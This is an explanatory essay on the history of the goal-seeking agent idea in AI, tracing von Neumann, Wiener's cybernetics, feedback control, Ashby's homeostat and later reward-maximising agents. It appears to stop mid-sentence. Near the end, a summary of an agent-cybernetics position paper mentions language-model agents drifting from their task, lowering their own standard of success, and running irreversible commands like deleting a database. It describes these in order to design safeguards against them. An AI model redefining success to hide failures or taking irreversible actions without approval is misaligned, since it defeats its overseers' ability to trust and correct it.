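# Von Neumann, cybernetics and the goal-seeking system in AI research

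## The claim about von Neumann and the ideas needed to test it

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that receives observations from its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Researchers usually give the agent a goal and judge it by how well its actions serve that goal. Examples include a chess program and a program that edits code, runs the tests and edits again. One common account traces this idea of an agent to the 1940s, particularly to John von Neumann and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

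Von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He worked on quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and the design of early computers, and he founded game theory. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at MIT, gave cybernetics its name. According to a Physics Today review of his biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, Wiener combined control and communications engineering, then extended the result to nervous systems and even human cultures.

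Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, made a strong version of the claim of descent in 2018. In a passage reproduced in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, he argued that Wiener's programme, with its ties to statistics, control theory and operations research, now dominates the field under a name that John McCarthy had apparently coined to set his own research apart from Wiener's. *Agents and Cybernetics*, an online guide to agents built on language models, makes the bolder claim that feedback toward a goal state is part of a foundation that "underpins every modern agent design".

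*A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, the historical section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, mentions neither man. It credits Richard Bellman with the mathematics of planning under uncertainty, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts with the formal neuron. A short history has to leave people out, so this is weak evidence against the claim, but it does suggest that the descent is less obvious than the claim's supporters make it sound.

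The claim is hard to test partly because von Neumann wrote about games, computers and automata (abstract machines that move from state to state by fixed rules) but did not combine these into a single theory of goal-seeking systems. His most general statement about machines and brains was a lecture in September 1948, printed as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A note to the printed version presents it "only as a general outline of ideas and of tendencies", with a detailed account to follow. His book-length treatment, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, was published in 1966, nine years after his death, "edited and completed" by Arthur Burks. Its main subject is machines that build copies of themselves.

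Later writers popularised the phrase "goal-seeking", among them A. Harry Klopf, who used it in the 1970s for systems that learn from reward. Von Neumann's nearest wording is in his book review *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine* (von Neumann, 1949), which described Wiener's subject as the reactions of "purposive mechanisms", artificial or living, to "their surroundings". These terms are close to the modern "agent" and "environment", but von Neumann was summarising Wiener's book.

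The main dates are these:

- 1928: von Neumann proves the minimax theorem, about two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Minimax means choosing the action whose worst result, against a best-playing opponent, is least bad.
- 1943: Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow publish "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which explains purpose by feedback.
- 1944: von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern publish *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.
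- 1946–1953: the Macy Foundation hosts the meetings at which cybernetics takes shape. The chronology in *The Cybernetics Movement* puts the first on 8 and 9 March 1946, at the Beekman Hotel in New York.
- 1957: von Neumann dies, aged 53.

### The agent and its environment

In the modern picture, an agent interacts with an environment, which is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect and that its observations come from. The agent acts, the environment changes, the agent receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation.

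*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) formalizes this under the heading "The Cybernetic Agent Model". In cycle k, the agent's policy chooses an action, y_k, and may use the whole history of earlier actions and inputs to do so. The environment then returns an input, x_k, which may also depend on the whole history and may involve chance. Hutter pictures the simplest case as two computers joined by tapes, where each reads what the other writes and has a private work tape.

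Hutter notes that the two boxes are interchangeable up to this point, since nothing in the diagram determines which computer is the agent. He breaks the symmetry by adding a goal. He splits each input into an ordinary observation, o_k, and a number, r_k, called the reward, and the agent's task is to maximize the total reward. He gives the goal to only one side because he expects that people will eventually be the environment and will want to tell the machine what counts as good, rather than have it tell them.

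In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use a number, the reward, to convey the goal to the agent because the alternatives have drawbacks. If designers built the goal into the agent, each agent would have only one goal. Explaining the goal directly does not work well even with a dog. A reward signal avoids both problems because the environment defines the goal by when it gives reward. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but their definition of intelligence excludes that case.

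A household thermostat set to 20 degrees fits the loop. Its observation is a temperature reading, its action is to switch the heater on or off, and its policy is a single rule that the heater is on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The heater and the room make up its environment, though the definition also allows us to count the heater as part of the agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the boundary between agent and environment among the open questions of their field. They point out that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment but no standard model of an agent.

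If even a thermostat has the loop, then finding it in 1940s cybernetics gives little support to the claim of descent. The form of the goal distinguishes the candidates much better.

### Goals to reach and goals to maximise

A target goal is a state to reach or hold. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The error, the gap between the present state and the target, is 3 degrees, so the thermostat switches the heater on. When the reading gets to 20, the error is near zero, and the thermostat switches the heater off and does nothing more until the room cools again.

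The cyberneticians studied this kind of goal. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* says that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow treated purposive behaviour as the work of a mechanism that minimises error in this sense. Von Neumann's review defines feedback similarly. A feedback arrangement senses which way to adjust the controls to bring a mechanism nearer to "a certain desired relationship" with its surroundings, makes the adjustment, and so gradually finds the desired position.

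A maximised goal is a number to make as large as possible, with no level at which the system is done. Suppose the thermostat is replaced by a controller programmed to maximise a comfort score, calculated from ratings that the occupants enter on a panel. At 20 degrees the score is 70. At 21.5 degrees it is 74, and with the blinds down it reaches 78. The goal doesn't define 78 as enough, and 79 would be better, so the controller has reason to keep testing new settings for as long as it runs. There may well be a highest possible score, but the controller need never reach it. Abel and colleagues quote Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on learning from reward, as saying that such an agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", whether or not it ever reaches the maximum.

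The two controllers also need different information. The thermostat only has to detect whether the room is above or below 20 degrees. The comfort controller has to compare settings, including ones it has never used, so it must either experiment with them or predict their effects.

In Hutter's notation, an agent that runs for m cycles collects a total of

V = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m

and the best policy is the one with the largest V. Where chance plays a part, it is the one with the largest V on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

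One can object that this is only a matter of notation, because any target can be rewritten as a score. Let T be the room temperature, and let the score at each hourly reading be −|T − 20|, which is minus the number of degrees by which the room misses 20. The highest possible score is then zero, reached at exactly 20 degrees. Engineers routinely rewrite targets this way. Russell and Norvig describe a "standard model" in which people supply an objective and build a machine to optimise it, and they count control theory, where a controller minimises a cost function, as one case of that model.

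The objection is right about any single moment, since at 17 degrees both versions switch the heater on. They behave differently once the controller can predict and is scored on its total over a long period. If the power fails for two hours one night and the room is 3 degrees too cold throughout, the controller loses 6 points. If it can foresee the failure and start a backup generator, it can avoid that loss, and a policy that maximises the total will start the generator (unless doing so loses points somewhere else). The thermostat's one-line policy contains nothing about generators. The rewritten goal still includes 20 degrees, but it also rewards anything that helps keep the room at that temperature in future.

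Writers on AI have not consistently distinguished between goals that are targets and goals that are maximised. The 2003 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, as summarised in Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents and Multi Agent Systems* (2024), sorts agents into five classes and lists "goal-based" and "utility-based" agents separately. A utility function gives each outcome a number such that preferred options have higher expected numbers, so utility-based agents have maximised goals. In the same year Hutter treated the two kinds of goal as one. He held that nearly every known aspect of intelligence can be described as the pursuit of a goal or, more exactly, as "maximizing some utility function".

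The two forms of goal have different historical sources. Wiener's circle studied feedback toward a target, while *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* treats goals as numbers to be maximised. Hutter's "cybernetic" agent has both a feedback loop and a number to maximise, so a claim that it descends from "von Neumann and early cybernetics" combines two separate lines of descent.

### Debt, parallel invention and resemblance

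Three different things can lie behind a statement that one idea comes from another.

The strongest evidence of influence is a documented connection, such as a citation, a recorded conversation or a shared employer. Hutter's work clearly has such a connection to von Neumann. He describes his account of agents in known environments as "the essence of sequential decision theory" in a new form, and the works he cites for it include von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on games and Bellman's 1957 book. His work offers less support for Wiener's influence, because the passage that introduces the agent as a cybernetic system cites only Russell and Norvig.

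Personal contact is weaker evidence than citation because it shows only that an idea could have passed between two people, not that it did. Von Neumann and Wiener had plenty of contact. In January 1945 they brought engineers, mathematicians and brain researchers together at Princeton, where von Neumann spoke on computing machines and Wiener on communication engineering. In *Cybernetics*, a magazine article from the same year as his book, Wiener (1948) named both von Neumann and Morgenstern among the scientists who had joined his group. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes von Neumann taking part in heated debates about the mechanisms of memory in the brain at several cybernetics meetings. These debates and the Princeton talk on computers place him firmly inside the movement, but they don't show what, if anything, he contributed to it on the subject of goals.

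The second possibility is parallel invention, in which two people reach the same idea independently. It can be hard to distinguish from debt, as an episode from John McCarthy's early career shows. McCarthy, who later coined the term "artificial intelligence", arrived at Princeton as a graduate student in September 1949. He had one interview with von Neumann, which he described almost sixty years later in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). McCarthy proposed to represent a brain and its environment by finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states. Nilsson's *John McCarthy* (2012) specifies two interacting automata, one for the brain and one for the environment, which is very nearly the modern loop.

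Von Neumann told McCarthy to write up the idea. McCarthy never did, because he decided that the structure of an automaton could not represent what a brain knows. Someone else, whom he did not name, "re-invented it, and published it".

By McCarthy's account, the idea passed from him to von Neumann, though the dates and addresses alone would probably lead one to guess the reverse. Nilsson traces its beginnings to McCarthy's time at Caltech, before he moved to Princeton. Some influence from von Neumann is still possible. In September 1948 McCarthy attended the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, where von Neumann gave his automata lecture, and he credited the symposium with starting him on machine intelligence. When he went back to the proceedings many years later, he found no hint of the subject in them. The evidence for the episode is largely McCarthy's memory, and "re-invented" is his judgement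 of another person's work.

Contact with a field can also lead people to reject it. In a book review quoted in *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024), McCarthy explained that he invented the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. This link between cybernetics and AI is well documented, but it is evidence against the claim that AI descended from cybernetics.

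The last possibility is a resemblance that people notice afterwards. Such a resemblance can be exact without showing who learned from whom. Abel and colleagues report an example, a result published by Bowling and colleagues in 2023. When a goal is defined as a set of preferences among outcomes, a standard reward function can capture it if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory and a fifth about timing. This proof connects the reward in present-day learning systems to mathematics from the 1940s, but only the historical record can show whether the people who first built such systems got the idea of reward from von Neumann.

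## Goals as targets held by feedback

Machines that correct their own errors are far older than cybernetics. Ktesibios, a Greek engineer of the third century BC, needed a steady flow of water to drive a clock, so he devised a way to keep the water in the supply vessel at a constant level. According to *The Things We Do*, his solution worked much like the tank of a modern flush toilet. The new idea in the 1940s was to define purpose by this kind of mechanism.

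The idea came from a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, studied an animal or a machine only through its input (outside events that modify it) and its output (changes it makes in its surroundings). They left out its internal structure on purpose, so that one analysis would serve for both. They then sorted behaviour by a series of divisions, each of which splits one half of the division before it:

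- Active or passive. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy of its own output. A thrown stone and a soaring bird are passive.
- Purposeful or purposeless. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition where the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.
- With or without feedback. In purposeful behaviour with feedback, signals from the goal modify the action while it is under way.
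- Predictive or not. An amoeba simply follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be.

A clock is purposeless because its hands move toward no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. A gun is also purposeless, since someone can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because it steers by signals from its target ship, and contact with that ship is its final condition. Engineers call such machines servomechanisms.

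The torpedo works by negative feedback. Its distance from the goal controls its behaviour, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would carry it too far. (Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the input instead of correcting it.) Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Teleology, or explanation by ends, had a bad reputation because it seemed to require a cause that came later than its effect. The torpedo needs no such cause, because its rudder responds to where the ship is now.

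"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is slightly less consistent in identifying purpose with feedback than its reputation suggests. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it also lists purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to guide by sight. The two statements are consistent only if a signal received before the strike counts as feedback. Strictly, the paper equates feedback with teleological behaviour, which is a subclass of purposeful behaviour.

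### The anti-aircraft predictor

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, and other historians agree that the paper grew out of war work. Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, begins with a letter of 20 September 1940 in which Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research. Wiener went on to work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Najafi and Galison (2003), in an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy*, explain that this was difficult because a shell could take 20 seconds to reach a plane. The gunner had to aim at the plane's future position, and a straight-line forecast would be wrong if the pilot weaved from side to side.

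Wiener's machine was meant to record a plane's movements over the previous seconds, describe them statistically and project them forward. He had no access to the pilot, so he treated pilot and plane together as one servomechanism. He then treated the gunner on his own side the same way. According to Galison, this led Wiener to think that intention might be nothing more than self-correcting movement.

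The predictor failed as a weapon. Wiener (1942) reported the results in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, a month before the paper about purpose appeared. His first circuits forecast a straight course well but overshot enormously whenever the plane changed direction. Making the circuits steadier made the forecasts worse. To find the best compromise, he needed a number to minimise, and he chose the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions.

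Wiener knew that squared error was the wrong measure. The gunners wanted hits, and a shell that bursts 100 yards away is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away, yet squared error counts the second miss as roughly 300 times worse. He used it because he could find no mathematically workable measure of hits. So the founding project of cybernetics already involved both targets to reach and a score to optimise that stood in for the real aim.

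Bigelow built a rig to test the method. Clockwork moved a guide light across a wall, and an operator chased it with a second light. The operator's control set the second light's speed rather than its position, and was deliberately made to feel wrong in the hand. The task was too hard to do accurately, so the operator produced wandering tracks rather like a plane's. Wiener could predict these tracks to a significant degree. On a recorded flight, however, using 10 seconds of past data to forecast 20 seconds ahead did not substantially improve on existing methods. Galison says the useful range was a couple of seconds, though he adds that officials who saw the device found even that uncanny.

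Wiener himself first told the story of cybernetics growing out of the predictor, in the introduction to his 1948 book, so it calls for some caution. But the 1942 report supports two parts of the story, his partnership with Bigelow and an early struggle with overshoot.

### Gain, delay and tremor

A small calculation shows where overshoot comes from. Let x(t) be the error at step t, and suppose a controller subtracts a multiple k of the error, called the gain, at every step:

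x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) = (1 − k)·x(t)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error dies away when 1 − k is between −1 and 1, which means the gain k is between 0 and 2. At k = 0.5, the error halves each time. At k = 1.2, the controller overshoots, but each error is a fifth the size of the last. At k = 2, an error of 10 becomes −10, then 10 again, and keeps alternating forever.

Now suppose the correction arrives one step late, so that the controller acts on the previous error:

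x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Substituting a trial solution x(t) = z^t gives z² − z + k = 0, and the error dies away only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. When k is between 0 and 1/4, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the error settles. When k is above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair of size √k, so the error swings back and forth, and the swings shrink only if k is below 1. One step of delay has therefore cut the safe range of k from 0–2 to 0–1, and a second step would cut it to about 0–0.62.

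A gain of 1.2, which worked well with prompt corrections, now makes the error grow. Each controller in the table starts with an error of 10, and the two late ones are assumed to have had the same error one step earlier.

| Step | Gain 1.2, prompt | Gain 1.2, one step late | Gain 0.5, one step late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −14.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −11.6 | −2.5 |
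| 4 | 0.0 | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 19.1 | −1.3 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −10.1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −25.5 | 0.6 |

The problem starts between steps 1 and 2. The error is already −2, so the right correction is a small push upward. But the late controller still responds to the old error of 10 and pushes down by another 12. Negative feedback can turn into positive feedback in this way, because the controller is correcting an earlier error instead of the current one.

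Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same growing swings in a machine that chases a moving light and in people with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. These patients show no obvious problem at rest, but when one tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in voluntary movement. They attributed the swings to poor damping, of which delay is one common cause, but did not single out delay. Their evidence was the likeness between the two patterns, and the paper contains no measurements of either.

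The arithmetic also shows three remedies. One can lower the gain and accept slower correction, as in the last column, or speed up the signal. The system can also predict the error that will exist when the correction arrives and correct for that, as the cat does with the mouse.

### Ashby's homeostat and requisite variety

In all of these examples somebody has to choose the gain. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted a machine that would find workable settings for itself, and in 1948 he demonstrated one, the homeostat. As *The Cybernetics Movement* lists its parts, it had four units, with pivoted magnets, electrodes in troughs of water, valve amplifiers and stepping switches. It worked like this:

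1. A disturbance pushes one magnet away from the centre, which changes the electric current that its unit sends out.
2. That current moves the magnets of the other units, and their currents act back on the first.
3. If the settings (the strength and direction of each unit's effect on the others) happen to be suitable, the currents bring all four magnets back to the centre. This is ordinary negative feedback.
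4. If the settings are unsuitable, the magnets swing further out until one of them passes a fixed limit. The switch on that unit then steps to a new group of settings, which Ashby had drawn at random.
5. The units try again. The switches keep stepping until every magnet stays within its limits, and then they stop, which leaves the successful settings in place.

Ashby called this ability ultrastability. In the formula for a single error, suppose the gain starts at −0.5, so that the "correction" has the wrong sign. An error of 4 grows to 6, 9, 13.5 and then 20.25. If the limit is 15, the machine then draws a new gain at random, say from between −2 and 4, without having to identify why the old one failed. The error shrinks if the gain is between 0 and 2, which is a third of that range, so the machine needs three draws on average to find a gain that settles.

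Blind search takes much longer as units are added. Four such units would need 81 rounds on average if all had to draw a good gain in the same round, but fewer than six if each could keep a good gain while the others went on drawing. The homeostat's units fall somewhere in between because they act on each other, so a setting that works for one unit can stop working when its neighbour's switch moves.

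Ashby's other contribution, from his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, is the law of requisite variety, which limits what any regulator can do. Suppose that each hour a room becomes 0 to 7 whole degrees too cold, and that its heater can add either 0 or 4 degrees. The best policy is to leave the heater off when the room is 0 to 3 degrees too cold and turn it on otherwise. The room then ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too cold, so the heater has reduced eight possible disturbances to four possible results.

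No other pair of settings could do better. With the heater on one setting, different disturbances lead to different final temperatures, so at most two disturbances (one for each setting) can lead to the same one. To hold the room exactly at its target, the heater would need eight settings. In general, under the same condition,

log(number of results) ≥ log(number of disturbances) − log(number of responses)

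Variety is the logarithm of the number of distinct states something can take, and Ashby's slogan was that only variety can destroy variety. How his law of requisite variety applies depends heavily on which differences matter. If the occupants of a room don't mind being 3 degrees too cold, two heater settings are enough.

### Objections to feedback as purpose

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the 1943 definition in 1950. He argued, in Najafi and Galison's summary, that it ruled nothing out. Under the definition, a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve would be purposeful, because it has reached a final condition with a definite relation in time to another event. So would a brick that falls off a building and kills someone. A roulette wheel, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had used as their model of purposelessness, would become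 purposeful if someone weighted its rim with lead.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their 1943 paper. They accepted that the crooked roulette wheel was purposeful, but said it was passive, whereas a guided missile is active. That paper's classification had allowed only active behaviour to be purposeful, so this concession gave up part of it. They also pointed out that Taylor had offered no account of purpose. He admitted this but still thought they had left the fundamental questions unanswered.

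A narrower definition that requires feedback excludes the clock and the brick, since neither corrects errors on the way, but it has trouble excluding a marble in a bowl. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, notes that defenders of the systems approach look for two signs of a goal: the system can reach the same state from many starting points, and it returns there after a disturbance. The marble does both, though nobody thinks it has the goal of lying at the bottom.

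Bedau considers a series of repairs, most of them based on the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel. One requires at least two independent variables, but a pendulum hung on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature meets that requirement. Another requires two independent restoring forces, but a steel pendulum swinging above a magnet has them. Nagel also proposed that the balance must come from the system's own structure and not just from laws of nature. He had in mind the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate a steam engine's speed only while they are hitched to the engine. Bedau answers that a marble in a bowl also depends on structure, because it stops returning to the centre if the bowl is smashed.

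Bedau's own explanation for why the marble has no goal is that its behaviour does no good to anyone or anything. If the same marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, because the animal would benefit, even though the physics would be the same. Bedau concludes that no description of a system's causes and effects, however complicated, can settle whether it has a goal.

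The 1943 paper provides the basis for a better answer to the marble example than Nagel's. A marble is passive because the energy that returns it comes from the push that moved it. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a powered electromagnet, which is not passive in this sense, but nothing in it measures the bob's position and adjusts the magnet accordingly. A torpedo has a sensor, a power supply, and a link through which the sensor controls the power supply. Requiring all three would exclude every pendulum that Bedau describes. However, checking for them requires looking inside the object, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had set out to avoid.

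Bedau's view also has an awkward consequence, since it seems to imply that a thermostat loses its goal once its house is permanently abandoned, because it then benefits nobody. Yet the thermostat works exactly as before, and assuming a target of 20 degrees is still the best way to predict the temperature of the house.

The question of who the goal belongs to is harder to dismiss. Nahas (2025) argues in *Organisms as Agents* that a goal must come from an agent to whom we can ascribe it, and that cybernetics left this agent out. A knife gets its purpose from the person who makes or uses it, while an organism's growth and survival are its own goals. On this view, the torpedo's goal belongs to the navy that fired it and chose its target, and feedback explains only how the torpedo reaches the ship.

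### Agent cybernetics

Some researchers now want to apply these ideas to agents built on language models, which work through a task by calling software tools and reading the results. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a science of such agents called "agent cybernetics". It matches six ideas from cybernetics, including feedback, requisite variety and ultrastability, to six design principles. In this scheme, the system's state is the agent's context, meaning the text its language model takes as input, and the feedback is what its tools return.

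The match is closest for an agent that writes code. Each test run returns a list of passes and failures, so the target is zero failures and the number of failures is the error. Wang and colleagues describe a fault they call feedback blindness, in which the agent has the failed test in its context but repeats its previous plan. They propose that the surrounding software reject any edit after a failure unless the agent first gives a diagnosis.

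Their account of goal drift is more ambitious. As an agent works, its context fills up with tool outputs, error messages and half-finished subtasks, and the original instruction makes up less and less of it. The agent then starts to pursue local aims, such as getting the current block of code to compile, and neglects the task. In one of their examples, an agent sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and ends up comparing prompt-engineering benchmarks, although each step looked reasonable.

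Wang and colleagues propose two loops to prevent this. A fast loop puts the original specification back into the context every 20 to 50 steps, with lists of what the agent has finished, what remains and what is failing. If the failures don't decrease over several of these checks, a slow loop reformulates the goal or calls in a person. They present this as Ashby's ultrastability, but the homeostat changed its settings to stay within fixed limits, while their slow loop can change the limits themselves, that is, the agent's idea of what counts as success. An agent that can do this could remove a persistent error by lowering the standard, so it is important that they require evidence for a revised goal and, for research agents, explicit confirmation.

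The mathematics carries over only in part. Wang and colleagues note that an agent's feedback is text rather than a measured quantity, so there is no gain to calculate and no equivalent of the limits of 1 and 2. Still, they advise more cautious action where feedback is sparse and slow, as in research, which agrees with the delay example. Feedback also relies on the next step being able to undo a mistake, and it cannot undo a command that deletes a database. For such commands they require a person's approval, however confident the agent is.

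The evidence for these proposals is thin, because the paper is a position paper with no experiments. It describes typical failures, rates how urgent each principle is in three kinds of work, and argues that methods already in use, such as retrieving stored documents, make sense in cybernetic terms. That last argument is weak, because such a broad vocabulary can describe most methods after the fact. The recommendations are at least specific enough to test. One could run the same agent on the same long tasks, with and without the periodic reminders, and count how often the finished work meets the original specification.

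## What von Neumann himself said about purpose in brains and machines

Von Neumann's involvement in cybernetics began in October 1944, the year after three other men had explained purpose by feedback. Wiener wrote to him that month about a conversation with Howard Aiken, the builder of Harvard's Mark I calculator. Wiener wanted a meeting after the war on computing machines, communication, prediction and control. They didn't wait for the war to end. On 4 December Wiener sent an invitation on behalf of himself, Aiken and von Neumann, describing their subject as a field that "as yet is not even named". It went to McCulloch, Pitts, the neuroanatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó and four people who worked on statistics or scientific computing.

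On 28 December the organisers wrote to Herman Goldstine, who worked with von Neumann on computers for the army, that Wiener and Aiken had provisionally proposed a "Teleological Society". Its members would study how people and animals realise purposes in what they do, and how mechanical and electrical devices can imitate this. Sugimoto (杉本) quotes the letter in *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, a Japanese study of how Wiener's plans changed between 1942 and 1945. Von Neumann therefore put his name to a research programme about purpose, but according to the letter, the proposal came from Wiener and Aiken.

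### The Princeton meeting

The group met at Princeton on 6 and 7 January 1945, without Aiken, who could not come. On the second day, after the talks by von Neumann and Wiener, Lorente de Nó and McCulloch described what was known about the organisation of the brain. No minutes survive, but on 12 January von Neumann sent the participants a summary that divided the work among four groups:

- Filtering and prediction: Wiener and Pitts.
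- Fast computing applied to statistics: W. Edwards Deming, Ernest Vestine, Samuel Wilks and, if possible, von Neumann.
- Fast computing applied to differential equations, as in astronomy, ballistics and the flow of fluids: Aiken, Leland Cunningham, Goldstine and von Neumann.
- Neurology: Lorente de Nó, McCulloch and Pitts.

Von Neumann assigned himself to the two groups that would use computers for large calculations. He was also working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, where he needed such calculations. No group was devoted to purpose, although the proposed society was named after it.

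In a letter of 24 January, which Sugimoto quotes at length, Wiener complained to von Neumann that no group covered the step from the computing machine to the control machine, one of the most important parts of the project. He said this step involved turning continuous data into counted data, turning the counted result into the movement of a shaft, and detecting that movement by feedback.

Suppose a computer works out where an anti-aircraft gun should point. A sensor has to turn the plane's position into digits before the computer can start. A motor has to turn the answer into movement, and another sensor has to report whether the gun has moved far enough. On its own the computer only prints a number, but the sensors and motor give it observations and actions, which make it an agent in the modern sense.

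Von Neumann replied on 1 February that he was keen to see what Wiener and Pitts would write. He added that he had been thinking about "transitions and intermediate forms between counting and continuous processes". This is relevant to how data get into and out of a computer, but not to what the machine should do about its errors.

The society never formed. They had put it off until after the war because much of the work was secret and several government departments controlled parts of it. Sugimoto attributes the end of the plan to von Neumann turning down a post at MIT that Wiener had been counting on him to take. In July 1945 Wiener wrote that if the appointment came through, their plans for joint work in mathematics and physiology would follow "as a matter of course".

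Bigelow later attributed the society's failure at least partly to a clash of personalities among the organisers. The atomic bombs did drive Wiener and von Neumann apart. Lamm's *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders* describes how Wiener publicly opposed scientific cooperation with the military, while von Neumann became increasingly involved in government work on strategy and atomic energy. But they still attended the same meetings and wrote to each other in 1946, so a quarrel alone doesn't explain why the society failed. The loss of a shared base at MIT seems the more direct cause.

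### The first Macy meeting

The Macy meetings took over much of what the society would have done. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences, von Neumann and Lorente de Nó opened the first one, in March 1946, with surveys of digital computers and neurophysiology. Wiener then spoke on self-regulating mechanisms, and Rosenblueth on purposive behaviour.

According to the minutes used by Sugimoto, von Neumann began by remarking that the group was concerned with very intricate, purposive mechanisms. He said nothing more about purpose, and nothing about feedback. He compared neurons with vacuum tubes and the brain with a computer, and explained multipliers and relays. In the discussion he talked about memory, the complexity of neurons, and the speed at which a computer takes in and gives out data.

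In his afternoon talk, Wiener contrasted eighteenth-century clockwork with newer automata that have sense organs, such as the controls of anti-aircraft guns. He distinguished feedback that keeps a machine steady from feedback that drives it toward a goal, and stressed the second kind. Von Neumann's one remark shows that he accepted "purposive" as a description of the subject, but it is hard to derive a theory of purpose from it.

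### The letter of November 1946

By the end of that year, von Neumann thought the group had chosen the wrong thing to study. Lamm quotes a letter von Neumann wrote to Wiener on 29 November 1946. In it, he said that studying the brain with the tools of neurology was like trying to understand the ENIAC, an electronic computer that filled a large room, with no instrument smaller than about two feet across and "no methods of intervention more delicate than playing with a fire hose".

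Von Neumann proposed to start with viruses, including the bacteriophages that infect bacteria, because they are much simpler than cells, and to try to understand one completely. In Lamm's account, this also changed the question, because a virus's basic property is reproduction. A bacteriophage does nothing comparable to reaching for a glass of water, so a researcher has much less reason to ask about its purpose.

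The existing theory of the brain had another weakness besides the coarse instruments. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that networks of idealised neurons can compute anything computable, but McCulloch conceded in 1948 that this did not explain how the nervous system achieves any particular result. Because a network exists for every computable task, knowing that one exists for a given task reveals very little about the network in the brain.

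Von Neumann acted on his proposal in 1947 by pressing the organisers to invite a geneticist, as the American Society for Cybernetics records. Max Delbrück came in spring 1948, to a meeting whose first day was about language. He never returned, and years later he called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". In March 1949 von Neumann sent a message arguing that the brain has too few neurons to account for what people can do, so there must be further mechanisms, perhaps in the chemistry of the neuron. The debate ended when Pitts showed that the calculation was invalid.

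*Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) argues that von Neumann's search for an alternative to the existing brain models seriously damaged the theoretical core of cybernetics. That is a large claim, since the movement also had trouble with money and personalities. The letter does mark a split over the narrower question of purpose, after which Wiener kept asking what makes behaviour purposive, while von Neumann asked what a machine needs to reproduce.

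### Machines that copy themselves

Von Neumann presented his views at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948 to psychologists and biologists, whom he asked to be patient with an outsider. He separated the question of what an organism's elementary parts are like from the question of how the organisation of those parts makes the whole work. He said mathematicians would be drawn to the second question.

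Lamm points out that this reverses the approach of the 1943 paper, which treated the whole system as a closed box and looked only at its behaviour. Von Neumann treated the parts as closed boxes, whose behaviour he fixed by axioms, and studied how they fit together. This difference matters for purpose because a goal in the 1943 sense is a relation between a system and something outside it, and one can describe a machine's internal wiring in full without mentioning any such relation.

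His scheme for self-reproduction, which Lamm quotes from a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949, has four ingredients:

- φ(X), a description of a machine X in the form of a list of building instructions.
- A, a constructor, which builds X when it receives φ(X).
- B, a copier, which duplicates φ(X) without carrying out the instructions.
- C, a control, which switches A and B on in the right order.

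The machine works through these steps:

1. C makes B produce two copies of φ(X).
2. C makes A build X, which uses up one of the copies.
3. C attaches the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

The result is X together with its own description. Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself. Then

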